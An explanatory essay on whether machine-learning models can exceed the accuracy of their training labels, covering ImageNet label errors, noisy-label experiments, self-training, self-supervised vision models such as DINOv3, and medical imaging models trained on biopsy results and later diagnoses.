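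ViT-3B's lead over labeller E is about four images, which could easily be chance. Greedy Soups is about a dozen images ahead, and its lead comes entirely from images of animals and other living things. The panel re-examined the models' mistakes one by one but only rescored E's old answers, which favours the models a little. On this measure, the best models of 2022 had probably passed the best trained labeller on ImageNet as a whole, though not on everyday objects.

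Expert panels are too slow to review every new model. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) wrote a program that sorts mistakes automatically, and ran it on 962 models. It tries the most excusable explanations first, checking whether the model's answer is a synonym or a broader term, such as "tusker" for an African elephant, and then whether it names another object in the picture. Next it checks for confusion between similar classes, using 161 groups the team drew up by hand, and for the other causes on Vasudevan's list. Any mistake that fits none of these explanations counts as a severe failure.

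The program's explanation matched that of Vasudevan's panel for 73 percent of the ViT-3B mistakes that both could explain. Up to 60 percent of a model's apparent mistakes were correct names for other objects in the picture. The number of such cases rises at first, as models become more accurate and recognise more objects, and then falls. Peychev and colleagues attribute the fall to models learning which correct answer ImageNet uses as its label, as with the desktop computers.

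As models improved, severe mistakes fell faster than total mistakes. For man-made objects, the share of mistakes the program left unexplained began to drop about three times as fast once a model's multi-label accuracy passed 93 percent. So learning labelling habits accounts for only part of the progress on ImageNet.

### Using models to find wrong labels

If a model is often right where its labels are wrong, people can use it to find the wrong labels. The basic idea is to look for examples where the model confidently disagrees. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a method called confident learning. They started with a model that hadn't trained on the labels it was going to check, and calculated for each example

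margin = probability of the given label − highest probability of any other label

Suppose someone has labelled a picture of a cheetah "tiger", and the model gives "tiger" a probability of 0.05 and "cheetah" 0.90. The margin is 0.05 − 0.90 = −0.85, so the label looks suspicious. The method also uses the model's probabilities to estimate how many labels are wrong, allowing for people confusing tigers with cheetahs more often than with CD players. If the estimate is 5,000, the method flags the 5,000 examples with the lowest margins.

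Five crowd workers then looked at each flagged image and chose the given label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. On ImageNet, the method flagged 5,440 of the 50,000 validation images. For 2,916 of these, fewer than three workers chose the given label alone, which gives the estimate that at least 6 percent of the labels are wrong. Northcutt and colleagues checked ten well-known image, text and sound test sets this way and found wrong labels in all of them. The error rate ranged from 0.15 percent for handwritten digits to about 10 percent for quick sketches, and averaged at least 3.3 percent.

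The method misses many errors. Experts checked a sample of the ImageNet images that it hadn't flagged and found a problem with 16 percent of them, so Northcutt and colleagues estimate that the true total is closer to 20 percent. This figure includes images where the given label and the model's suggestion are both correct. Without those images, the experts' results imply that about 9 percent of the labels are wrong, close to the 10 percent that Beyer and colleagues found. Much of the disagreement about ImageNet's error rate is therefore about whether an incomplete label counts as wrong.

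Northcutt and colleagues also found that stronger models seemed to copy more of the wrong labels. On 1,428 of the flagged images, most of the workers preferred the model's suggestion to the original label. Of 34 models tested on these images, NASNet ranked first against the original labels but 29th against the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. None of the models had trained on these images, so the larger ones had apparently learned the same mistakes from the training labels, as the theory predicts for mistakes that many labellers share.

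However, this evidence is weaker than it looks. All of the corrected labels are guesses by one network, ResNet-50, that workers confirmed, which gives similar networks such as ResNet-18 an advantage. The workers spent about 5 seconds on each image, while the experts spent 67 seconds and accepted fewer of the corrections. So some of the corrected labels must be wrong, and a strong model may have lost points for correct answers. Over the whole test set, correcting the labels barely changed the models' ranking.

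By 2026, models could find mistakes in the work of trained annotators too. Kisel and colleagues took 2,972 images on which their new labels contradicted the original ones. The labels from GPT-4o, a chatbot that can read images, differed from the new ones on about half of these images. Annotators looked at the images again, with four possible answers shown in random order and without their sources. In about half of the disputes, they replaced their label with GPT-4o's answer or added that answer to it. They didn't adopt its answer in the other half, so GPT-4o wasn't reliable enough to replace them. Volkov and colleagues conclude that people and models together label images better than either does alone.

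Researchers can also use two models to check a test set that nobody has relabelled. Volkov and colleagues used GPT-5.4 and an image model called SigLIP 2, which tend to make different mistakes. When both models gave the same answer for an image in the original validation set, that answer differed from the new labels 4.7 percent of the time. On ImageNetV2, a later collection of similar photographs, the shared answer differed from the existing label 11.2 percent of the time. They attribute the gap to wrong labels on at least 436 of ImageNetV2's 10,000 images. But ImageNetV2 has only one label per image, so in some of these cases the models may have correctly named another object in the photograph.

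All of these methods depend on a model disagreeing with the label, so they can't find a labelling mistake that the models also make. Beyer and colleagues kept the original label without review on half of the images because every model agreed with it. If the models had learned to call a sidewinder a "Saharan horned viper", as the official label on one photograph does, nobody would have checked it. Volkov and colleagues settled the question by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah, whereas adding more models of the same kind might not have settled it.

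Models can also clean training labels. Beyer and colleagues split ImageNet's training images into ten parts, trained BiT-L on nine of them and compared its predictions with the labels on the remaining part. They repeated this for each part and removed every image where the prediction and label disagreed, about a tenth of the total. They then compared ResNet-50 networks trained on the full and cleaned sets. With the full set, ReaL accuracy fell from 82.5 percent after 90 passes through the data to 81.6 percent after 900. With the cleaned set, it rose from 82.8 to 83.3 percent. Removing images improved accuracy, but BiT-L's choice of which to remove depended partly on training data from outside ImageNet.

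## Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

Nobody knows all the correct labels for ImageNet, so any claim that a model is more accurate than its labels depends on somebody's later judgement. Researchers can avoid this problem by starting with labels they trust and deliberately making some of them wrong. They train a model on the altered labels and test it against the original ones, which shows how much more accurate the model is than the labels it learned from.

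In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) changed labels in MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Before training, they gave each label a 50 percent chance of changing to one of the other nine digits, picked at random. A simple network trained on 50,000 of these images misread 2.29 percent of the test digits, compared with 1.01 percent for a network trained on correct labels. The error was still only 8.23 percent when 80 percent of the labels were wrong, and it rose sharply only when the labels were close to random.

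Each image kept the same label throughout training, so the network never received the correct label for a mislabeled image. It had to rely on the labels of similar images, among which the correct digit was still by far the most common.

Guan and colleagues also worked out what an unreliable label is worth. If a share a of the labels is right and the mistakes are random, each label carries this fraction of the information in a correct one:

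[ln 10 + a ln a + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/9)] / ln 10

The fraction is 1 when every label is right and 0 when a is 0.1, which is no better than guessing. When half the labels are wrong, it is 0.22, so four or five labels are needed to match one correct label. When 80 percent are wrong, about 52 are needed. In practice, 60,000 such labels did about as well as 1,000 correct ones, a ratio of 60 to one, which is better than the 81 to one given by the worst-case theory.

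Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and one of Guan's co-authors, describes the experiment in Sana's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a podcast interview. The interviewer asked whether language models need something like AlphaGo's games against itself to get beyond human knowledge. Hinton thought that might well help but wasn't entirely necessary, and cited the digit experiment as an example. He compared the network to a student who dismisses half of what an advisor says as rubbish, learns from the other half and ends up smarter than the advisor.

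The comparison is a bit generous, because a real advisor's mistakes aren't random. Guan and colleagues claim only that a network can beat its teacher "provided the teacher's errors are random".

### A hundred random labels for every correct one

Replacing a correct label with a wrong one both adds an error and removes a correct example. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, separated these effects by keeping every correctly labelled image and adding increasing numbers of randomly labelled ones. Some random labels are right by chance, so with 100 of them for each original label, 11 of every 101 digit labels are correct on average, compared with 10.1 if all were random.

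| | Random labels per correct label | Share of labels that are right | Best network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 100 | 10.9% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten classes) | 10 | 18.2% | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 16.8% | 70% (five guesses) |

The ImageNet score is less impressive than it looks, because the network was allowed five guesses per image, and the winner of the 2014 competition scored 93 percent under the same rule. More powerful networks were less affected by the label noise. When the digits had 100 random labels for each correct one, the simplest kind of network scored 40 percent and a four-layer convolutional network scored 91 percent.

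Rolnick and colleagues reused the same images, so each one appeared many times, once with its correct label and otherwise with random ones. A network could in principle tally the labels for each image, which it can't do with ordinary data. They therefore repeated the digit test with 2,500 correct labels and put the random labels on new images, with essentially the same results.

The network needs more data when more of the labels are random. To read 90 percent of the digits correctly, it needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. The whole training set, including the random labels, grew from 22,000 examples to 510,000, a factor of 23. The theory, in which the amount of data grows as 1/κ², predicts a factor of about 21. Data beyond the necessary amount hardly raised accuracy.

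Rolnick and colleagues also tested mistakes concentrated on particular classes, with 20 added labels for each correct digit. Accuracy stayed close to its level under evenly spread mistakes until the most common wrong label was almost as common as the right one. Accuracy fell slightly less when the mistakes were concentrated on easily confused digits than when they were concentrated on digits chosen at random. In another test, putting random CIFAR-10 labels on photographs of things outside its ten classes lowered accuracy only about half as much as mislabelling CIFAR-10's own photographs, and putting random labels on static did not lower it.

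In all of these tests, the chance of a wrong label depended at most on the class, so a badly written 7 was no more likely to be labelled "1" than a neat one. People make more mistakes on badly written digits, so these results may overstate how well models tolerate errors in human labels.

### Patterns first, exceptions later

Networks can also memorize wrong labels. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) describes training standard image networks after replacing all the true labels with random ones. The networks fitted the random labels easily but did no better than chance on new images. A network trained on half-wrong labels could also have memorized them, so its correct answers on the digits need an explanation.

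*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) gives an example of pure memorisation, a program that stores every training image and answers with the label of the most similar one. If half the labels are wrong, the program is wrong about half the time, so the ceiling argument holds for it. If it instead takes a vote among the 25 most similar images, it is hardly ever wrong, because more examples contribute to each answer.

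Neural networks tend to behave like the voting program at first and more like the other program later. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) credits the 2017 paper with the finding that networks often learn simpler structure before they fit noise. The loss function helps explain why. Each training example pushes the network towards its label with a strength of 1 − q, where q is the probability that the network already gives that label. Suppose 80 percent of the labels are right and there are ten classes. At the start, every q is about 0.1, so the correct labels supply 80 percent of the total push. They also push in consistent directions, because all the 3s have similar shapes, whereas the pushes from the wrong labels largely cancel out.

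Later, the network might give the correct labels a probability of 0.95 and the wrong ones 0.01. The push from the correct labels is now 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, and the push from the wrong ones is 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.198. The wrong labels therefore supply 83 percent of the total push, although what the network has learned about how a 3 looks has hardly changed. It can lower the loss further only by learning details specific to individual images, such as a stray mark on one particular 3 labeled "8". Its score on the training labels keeps rising, but its accuracy on new images starts to fall. The ImageNet network that lost 0.9 points between 90 and 900 passes through the data shows a mild form of this.

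To limit the effect of wrong labels, developers can stop training early, use a network too small to memorize them, or average over more examples at each step. Rolnick and colleagues trained on batches of 128 images. With 100 random labels for each correct one, a batch contains only one or two labels that are certain to be right, so each step provides little useful signal. Larger batches made a network more accurate, and lower learning rates (smaller changes at each step) worked better as the noise increased. When the researchers simulated an infinitely large batch, added noise no longer reduced accuracy.

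A network can learn useful features even while memorising wrong labels. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) reports on networks that were trained on altered copies of each image, as most networks now are, but with completely random labels. The earlier layers still learned useful features, and only the last layers fitted the random labels. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explores the related idea that a network's inner layers may hold more information about the true classes than its answers reveal.

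### Real mistakes at the same error rate

In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid Mechanical Turk workers to relabel the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, to find out whether human mistakes are as harmless as random ones. The photographs are only 32 pixels wide, and workers earned three cents for every ten they labelled. A total of 747 workers took part, three for each photograph, and about 18 percent of their labels were wrong. A majority vote reduced this to 9 percent. The researchers also made a deliberately bad set, CIFAR-10N's "worst" labels, by picking a wrong label wherever any of the three workers had given one, which raised the error rate to 40 percent. For CIFAR-100N, which has 100 classes, one worker labelled each photograph, and 40 percent of the labels were wrong.

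Wei and colleagues then made simulated labels with the same confusion rates between classes as the workers' labels. If workers had labeled 25 percent of trucks as cars, the researchers did the same but chose the trucks at random. The first row of the table gives the accuracy of the training labels in percent, and the other rows give the accuracy of networks on test photographs.

| | Vote of three | Single worker | Worst of three | 100 classes |
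|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training labels | 91.0 | 82.8 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Ordinary training, simulated mistakes | 92.1 | 91.0 | 86.7 | 56.7 |
| Ordinary training, human mistakes | 87.8 | 85.0 | 77.7 | 55.5 |
| ELR, human mistakes | 92.4 | 91.5 | 83.6 | 58.9 |
| DivideMix, human mistakes | 95.0 | 95.2 | 92.6 | 71.1 |

With ordinary training on ten classes, human mistakes lowered accuracy much more than simulated ones. A network trained on true labels scored 92.9 percent. The simulated mistakes in the first column lowered that by less than a point, while the human ones lowered it by about five, leaving the network less accurate than the voted labels it had learned from. With 100 classes, the network trained on human labels also scored below its labels, which came from single workers instead of a vote.

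This seems to happen because people mislabel the same kinds of photograph. When Wei and colleagues sorted each class into five groups of similar images, the mistakes differed between groups far more than chance would explain. A network trained on many blurry trucks labelled "car" learns that pattern. Networks also became confident in wrong human labels more readily than in wrong simulated ones.

The simulation made much less difference with 100 classes. One reason may be that workers confused some classes so often that the errors did harm even when spread at random. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label was wrong, and the simulation would have reproduced that. The error rate for the 100 classes is also somewhat inflated. For example, photographs of a man holding a flatfish are officially labelled "flatfish", so the many workers who reasonably answered "man" were counted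 as wrong.

The biggest lead over the labels, in the "worst" column, is misleading. Only 59.8 percent of those labels are correct because the researchers used the true answers to pick out the workers' mistakes, so that figure doesn't measure any worker's accuracy. The ordinary network's 77.7 percent is well above it but below the workers' average of about 82 percent.

Better training methods improve the results. ELR (early-learning regularization) discourages a network from moving away from what it learned early on, before it began to memorise. DivideMix uses two networks to pick out the examples whose labels look reliable, and also uses the other photographs without trusting their labels. Trained on single workers' labels, it scored 95.2 percent, 12 points above the accuracy of those labels and 4 above that of the three-worker vote. Its score on human mistakes was never more than a point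 below its score on simulated ones. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove that evenly spread mistakes need no special treatment if there is enough data. They conjecture that special methods that still use the noisy data will help with other kinds of mistakes, and the DivideMix results agree with this. DivideMix also used stronger data augmentation than ordinary training, so not all of its lead comes from handling mistakes better.

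So a network can learn from people who are right 82 percent of the time and be right 95 percent of the time itself. But those people were in a hurry. For another collection, CIFAR-10H, people labelled the test photographs with no time limit, and the organisers excluded anyone who did badly on easy ones. About 5 percent of those labels are wrong, according to Wei and colleagues. DivideMix therefore surpassed the typical worker who supplied its labels and roughly equalled a typical careful person. It is unknown whether it also surpassed the best of the 747 workers, as transcendence requires.

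Doctors disagree even more than the Mechanical Turk workers did. In their main experiment, Guan and colleagues trained networks to grade photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease on a five-point scale. Two doctors grading the same photograph agreed 55.4 percent of the time, and a doctor who later regraded a photograph gave the same grade 70.7 percent of the time. Three retina specialists decided the answers for the test photographs, discussing each disagreement until they reached a consensus. A network trained on the doctors' average opinion was wrong on 23.8 percent of the test photographs. Predicting each doctor's grade separately and averaging the predictions reduced this to 21.9 percent, and weighting some doctors more than others reduced it to 20.6 percent.

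That last network was right 79.4 percent of the time. By the square-root rule, doctors who agree on 55.4 percent of photographs are right on at most about 74 percent on average, which suggests that the network was more accurate than the typical doctor whose labels it learned from. This is only a hint, because the doctors weren't graded on the specialists' test, and the training photographs included more diseased eyes than the validation photographs did.

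### A student that learns from a model's labels

DivideMix can use photographs whose labels it flags as unreliable. Self-training extends this to photographs that nobody has labelled. A teacher model, trained on human labels, assigns labels to a large collection of new images, and a student model learns from both the human labels and the teacher's.

This method produced Noisy Student, the network that scored half a point above ImageNet's own labels in the 2020 relabelling. In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) started with a teacher that had 85.0 percent top-1 accuracy on ImageNet. They ran a small classifier over 300 million images from a Google collection, ignoring the existing labels, and kept those it assigned to a class with a probability above 0.3. After balancing the classes, they had 81 million distinct images. The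 teacher gave each image a probability for every class, and a student with seven times as many parameters learned from these predictions and from ImageNet.

The teacher saw clean pictures, but the student trained with "noise". The researchers randomly distorted its pictures, switched off random parts of its network and skipped random layers. The student scored 87.6 percent. It then became the teacher for a new student, which scored 88.1, and a third round reached 88.4. A network of the same size trained on the human labels alone scored 85.5, so size accounts for only half a point of the 3.4-point gain over the first teacher.

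A student that copies its teacher's answers has no obvious reason to do better than the teacher, since a perfect copy would already have the lowest possible loss on the new images. Xie and colleagues thought the noise explained the student's improvement, and tested this with a medium-sized network as both teacher and student.

| | Top-1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Human labels only (the teacher) | 84.0 |
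| Student with all the noise | 85.1 |
| Student without distorted pictures of the new images | 84.6 |
| Student without any noise on the new images | 84.3 |
| Noise added to the teacher as well | 84.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from the noise, though a small part remains without it. The teacher has an easier task than the student because it labels a clear picture, while the student has to reach the same answer from a distorted one. Similarly, the network trained on mosaics and stickers learned from labels that people had given to clear photographs.

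The student's size also affected its accuracy. A teacher that scored 83.2 percent produced a student of its own size that scored 84.0 and a larger one that scored 84.7. The larger network scored only 84.0 when it learned from human labels alone, so labels from a weaker model improved it. For a student of the teacher's size, increasing the number of new images from about 1 million to 8 million raised the score from 83.4 to 83.9 percent, and using all 130 million (counting duplicates) raised it only to 84.0.

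The students still needed the human labels. Those that learned only from the teacher's labels were four to five points less accurate than networks trained on ImageNet alone. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the new images being very different from ImageNet's, which suggests that the student needs the original examples to stay accurate.

The new images show how much the appearance of a thing can vary and which pictures resemble each other, but not what people call things. If the teacher recognises a dragonfly in most pictures but misses it against an unusual background, the student can learn from the easy pictures features that also appear in the hard ones. The largest gains were on hard pictures. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because models get them wrong, accuracy rose from 49.6 percent with human labels alone to 83.7 percent. In an example they picked themselves, Xie and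 colleagues also show the student correctly identifying a swing in a badly corrupted picture that people can barely recognise.

Knowing what things look like may even have helped more than extra labels. BiT-L trained on images from the same Google collection with their rough labels and scored 87.5 percent, nearly a point less than Noisy Student, although the two networks differ in other ways. But a student can't learn from self-training that a name is wrong. If the teacher has learned from ImageNet's labels to call a sidewinder a horned viper, it will give the same name to every sidewinder among the new images, and the student will see the mistake far more often than the teacher did.

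## Vision trained without human judgements

Noisy Student learned mostly from photographs without human labels, but its first teacher model was trained on ImageNet's human labels. Other vision systems depend less on human labels. Some learn from photographs alone, and others learn from labels that record a measurement or a later event, such as a biopsy result or a diagnosis two years after a scan. The argument for a human ceiling depends on the training data reflecting how well people do a task. Photographs and biopsy results don't reflect that, so there is no particular reason to expect a model that matched them perfectly to stop at human level.

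### Learning from photographs alone

DINO, a method that researchers at Facebook (now Meta) introduced in 2021, trains a network to give matching outputs for different pieces of the same photograph. A program cuts out several pieces, some large and some small, and blurs them or changes their colours. Two networks of the same design, a teacher and a student, process the pieces. The teacher receives only large ones, while the student receives all of them. Each network assigns probabilities to a long list of categories with no names or fixed meanings. Training adjusts the student to lower the usual cross-entropy loss, with the teacher's probabilities in place of human labels.

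Suppose the photograph shows a whippet on a lawn. The teacher gives category 17 a probability of 0.9 from a piece that shows the whole dog, while the student gives it 0.2 from a piece that shows only an ear. If all the other categories are combined into one, the loss is 1.47, and it would fall to 0.33 if the student also gave 0.9. To lower the loss across photographs of thousands of dogs, the student has to learn which ears go with which bodies.

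The teacher doesn't train directly. After each step, its internal numbers move slightly towards the student's:

new teacher = m × old teacher + (1 − m) × student

where m is close to 1, for instance 0.999. Both networks start with random numbers, so the teacher's first outputs mean nothing. Orhan (2021), in *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need*, explains why the student improves anyway. The two networks receive different versions of the picture, so the teacher's output always contains something new for the student, and the averaging passes the student's progress back to the teacher. The networks could also reach a very low loss by putting every photograph in the same category. DINO prevents this by adjusting the teacher's outputs so that no category takes over.

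The masked autoencoder (MAE), which Kaiming He and colleagues introduced in 2021, learns by filling in missing parts of images. A program divides a photograph into, say, 196 square patches and hides about three quarters of them. One network processes the 49 visible patches. A second, smaller network takes the first one's output and predicts the hidden pixels, and the loss is the average squared difference from the real pixels. After training, developers discard the second network and keep the first. Information about how dogs are built helps predict a missing leg, so the first network tends to learn such things. But much of the loss comes from fine detail, like the exact pattern of the grass, which hardly matters for recognising objects.

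In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) combined matching with masking. Their network, with 6.7 billion adjustable numbers, matches outputs between pieces of a photograph as DINO does. Training also hides some patches from the student, which has to predict the teacher's output for them instead of their pixels. Siméoni and colleagues credit earlier work with showing that predicting a learned description of the missing part gives more powerful features than predicting pixels.

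### DINOv3 against labels and captions

DINOv3's categories have no names, so the network can't be tested on ImageNet by itself. The researchers froze it and trained one extra layer on ImageNet's labelled training photographs. For each class, this layer computes a weighted sum of 4,096 numbers from the network. The layer has about 4.1 million weights, less than a thousandth of the total.

The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent for several networks tested this way. The ReaL column uses the labels that Beyer and colleagues collected in 2020. ImageNet-A and ObjectNet contain deliberately difficult photographs, and iNaturalist contains plant and animal species. The scores for ViT-22B come from a slightly different procedure, so they are only roughly comparable with the others.

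| | Learned from | ImageNet | ReaL | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | iNaturalist 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Images only | 88.4 | 90.4 | 86.9 | 79.0 | 89.8 |
| DINOv2 (its predecessor) | Images only | 87.3 | 89.9 | 81.7 | 66.4 | 86.1 |
| PEcore | Images with text | 89.3 | 90.4 | 89.0 | 80.2 | 87.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | Images with text | 89.1 | 90.5 | 84.6 | 78.6 | 82.7 |
| ViT-22B | Labelled images | 89.5 | 90.9 | 83.8 | 74.3 | |

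DINOv3 is slightly behind the caption-trained networks on ImageNet's original labels and level with them on the ReaL labels. Part of the caption-trained networks' lead may therefore come from predicting which correct answer ImageNet uses as the label. Siméoni and colleagues describe DINOv3 as the first self-supervised network to match label-trained and caption-trained ones at naming objects. The result has some independent support, since *CanViT* (2026) reports that an outside group trained its own extra layers for five smaller DINOv3 networks and matched or exceeded Meta's published ReaL scores.

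DINOv3 is much better than the caption-trained networks at locating things. In one test, a program used each network's outputs for small patches of a picture to separate an object from its background, without any labels. It found the object in 66.1 percent of the pictures in a standard collection with DINOv3, compared with 20.5 percent with SigLIP 2 and 14.2 percent with PEcore. A likely reason is that captions usually name the things in a picture but rarely describe their positions or outlines. Training on captions may even have led those networks to discard such details, because it did not reward keeping them.

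### What people still contribute

People took DINOv3's training photographs, and photographers tend to put one main subject in the frame, so two pieces of a picture are likely to show the same thing, which DINO relies on. The researchers also chose which photographs to use. They started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts, balanced the kinds of picture, and added photographs similar to those in existing research collections. In shorter trial runs, a network trained on this mixture scored 87.2 percent on ImageNet, compared with 84.8 percent for one trained on unselected images. On iNaturalist, the scores were 87.0 and 70.1 percent. A tenth of DINOv3's training steps used only ImageNet's photographs, without their labels, but ImageNet's workers had already thrown out the pictures that didn't clearly show the object.

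Researchers also decide how to alter the pieces. If a program changes their colours at random, the network learns to give colour less weight. That helps it recognise a car in any colour, but it could make the network worse at telling apart two bird species that differ only in head colour.

The biggest human contribution to the ImageNet score is the 1.28 million labels that trained the extra layer. Human knowledge can therefore still limit how well the system names things. Suppose two species of beetle look slightly different but everyone calls them by the same name. DINOv3 might give them clearly different outputs, since its training doesn't involve names. The extra layer would still learn to give both the same name, and this would count as correct if the test labels contained the same error.

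DINOv3 therefore shows that a network can learn nearly everything it needs for recognising objects without human answers. It doesn't show that the network is better than people, because nobody took these tests alongside it. Its ReaL score is just above the 90.0 percent that ImageNet's original labels achieved, a lead of about 180 images, but people supplied both sets of labels. (A language model's training has a closer link to human ability, because people chose the words it predicts, whereas a photographer doesn't choose each pixel.)

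### How much experience it takes

Orhan asked how much human-like visual experience these methods would need to match people on ImageNet. The training data were 1,301 hours (about 54 days) of video, including some 500 hours from head cameras worn by three young children, 640 hours of films, and recordings of adults going about their day. One set of networks learned with DINO, and another learned to tell which five-minute episode a frame came from.

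After this training, each network received 13 labelled photographs per ImageNet class, the same number as Russakovsky's two annotators had to consult. From their scores, Orhan set human level at 90 percent with five guesses. The networks reached about 43 percent. To estimate what more video would do, Orhan also trained networks on a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of it, then fitted a straight line:

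accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(hours of video)

The extrapolated line reaches 90 percent at 1.4 billion years of video for DINO and 0.9 million years for the other method. These estimates are far apart because the slopes differ slightly, with each tenfold increase in video adding roughly five points for DINO and seven for the other method. The data covered three tenfold increases, and the estimates extend the line by another seven to ten tenfold increases.

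The number of labelled photographs made an even bigger difference. Doubling it cut the estimates to 2.3 million and 6,400 years, and training an extra layer on all of ImageNet's labels cut them to 1,000 years and 3.9 years. This matters because the annotators already knew what most everyday objects were called, so with 13 photographs per class the networks had much less information than people did. Orhan acknowledges this and thinks a test on unfamiliar categories would be fairer.

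DINOv3 gives another reason to doubt the largest figures. Its main collection of 1.7 billion photographs equals about 11 years of video at the five frames per second that Orhan used. With an extra layer trained on all the labels, DINOv3 got 88.4 percent right on the first guess alone. The comparison is loose, because DINOv3 is far larger than Orhan's networks and its photographs vary much more than consecutive video frames, which look nearly alike and are closer to a child's experience.

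Orhan later made a much lower estimate in *Scaling may be all you need* (2023). The experiment used MAE and increased network size and image resolution along with the amount of video, up to about 5,000 hours. Orhan estimated that a network with 2.5 billion parameters could reach roughly human accuracy on ImageNet after 20,000 hours (2.3 years) of video. This is still an extrapolation, but it suggests that the earlier estimates were high more because of small networks and low-resolution images than because of a basic limit of self-supervised learning.

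### Labels from health records

When a label comes from a measurement, a model can learn to find things in a picture that people can't. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs of the retina from 284,335 patients. The labels, such as the patient's sex, age and blood pressure, came from health records rather than from anyone's reading of the photograph.

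The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 on new patients. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a model gives the higher score to the right member of a random pair, here one man and one woman. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows average errors for other facts about 12,026 patients from UK Biobank, a large British health study.

| | Networks | Guessing the average for everyone |
|---|---|---|
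| Age (years) | 3.26 | 7.06 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 11.35 | 14.57 |
| Body mass index | 3.29 | 3.62 |

Some of these predictions were weak. Predictions of body mass index were hardly better than guessing, and the AUC for whether someone smokes was 0.71. A model that predicted heart attacks and similar events within five years had an AUC of 0.70, about the same as a standard risk calculator (0.72). The test included only 150 such events.

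Poplin's team compared the networks with guessing, not with doctors. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) tested about 210 people, including some 30 ophthalmologists, on the same task with an online quiz. The quiz taught them a rule based on the angle between blood vessels, let them practise on 50 photographs with feedback, and then tested them on another 50. They averaged 54 percent, and the ophthalmologists did not do significantly better than the rest. The best scores were around 70 percent, though with that many people a few would score that high by luck. A network that Dieck's team trained on UK Biobank photographs was right 82.9 percent of the time.

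The network used information in photographs of the retina that eye specialists hadn't noticed. It didn't beat people at a skill they had spent years learning, though, because it had far more practice than the participants and ophthalmologists don't need to work out a patient's sex from these photographs.

Researchers still don't fully understand what that information is. Ophthalmologists' guesses ranged from the thickness of the optic nerve to traces of mascara. When Dieck and colleagues covered parts of the photographs, the network's output usually changed most when the covered part was around the optic disc, where the blood vessels enter the eye. Networks of this kind also do worse on photographs from sources they weren't trained on. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) trained one on UK Biobank photographs in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*.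 According to *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, its accuracy fell from 86.5 percent to 78.6 percent on outside photographs, which is still well above the average person's score in the quiz.

In theory, a model might have learned this from people's guesses if people had a 54 percent chance of being right about every photograph and their mistakes were independent. By the 1/κ² rule, it would need about 156 times as many examples as with true labels. The quiz doesn't rule out these conditions. Pooling the participants' answers gave 58 percent accuracy, close to the roughly 59 percent that a vote among seven people with independent mistakes would give.

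But people who follow a rule about vessel angles will probably make the same mistake on any eye that is an exception to it, and more guesses wouldn't correct that. Dieck and colleagues cite an earlier team that got an AUC of 0.78 by combining vessel angles, colours and other features that people had identified. Training a model on guesses based on those features would do little to make it learn anything else about the eye.

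### Labels from biopsies and later diagnoses

Finding cancer is a fairer test, because radiologists train for it. *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer detection* (Alves, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI system with 68 radiologists from 12 countries, who had a median of nine years' experience. The system learned from CT scans of 2,224 patients. The right answers came from laboratory examination of tissue and at least three years of follow-up. This still involves some human judgement, because pathologists interpret the tissue, but tissue is much better evidence than a scan.

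The system's AUC was 0.92 and the radiologists' was 0.88 on 391 patients, 144 of whom had cancer. Alves's team had planned the comparison in advance, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The radiologists' figure is an average, so the best of the 68 may have done better than the system. OncoDaily's *Findings from the PANORAMA study* adds that the radiologists did not have the medical history or earlier scans they would normally consult.

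The biopsy labels may not explain the whole lead. A model trained on the opinions of many radiologists could also beat the average radiologist, by averaging out their random errors. To find out how much the biopsies contributed, researchers would have to train the same system on radiologists' opinions instead and compare the results.

A study of REDMOD, a system from the Mayo Clinic, comes closer to separating the two explanations. REDMOD measures hundreds of features of the pancreas's texture to look for cancer in scans that radiologists had originally read as normal, from patients who were diagnosed months or years later. HealthDay's *AI Model IDs Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma at Prediagnostic Stage* (2026) reports that the system was trained on 969 patients, 156 of whom were later diagnosed, and tested on another 493, including 63 who were later diagnosed.

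REDMOD detected 73 percent of the cancers that were diagnosed later (about 46 of 63 patients), and radiologists who re-examined the same scans detected 39 percent (about 25), according to BMJ Group's *Offers potential to shift diagnosis to early stage, treatable disease, say researchers*. On scans from more than two years before diagnosis, REDMOD detected 68 percent and the radiologists detected 23 percent.

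If REDMOD had learned from the original readings, all 156 of those training scans would have had the label "normal". The later diagnoses supplied information missing from the original readings. The second readings contained some of that information, so a model trained on them might have learned to find part of what REDMOD found.

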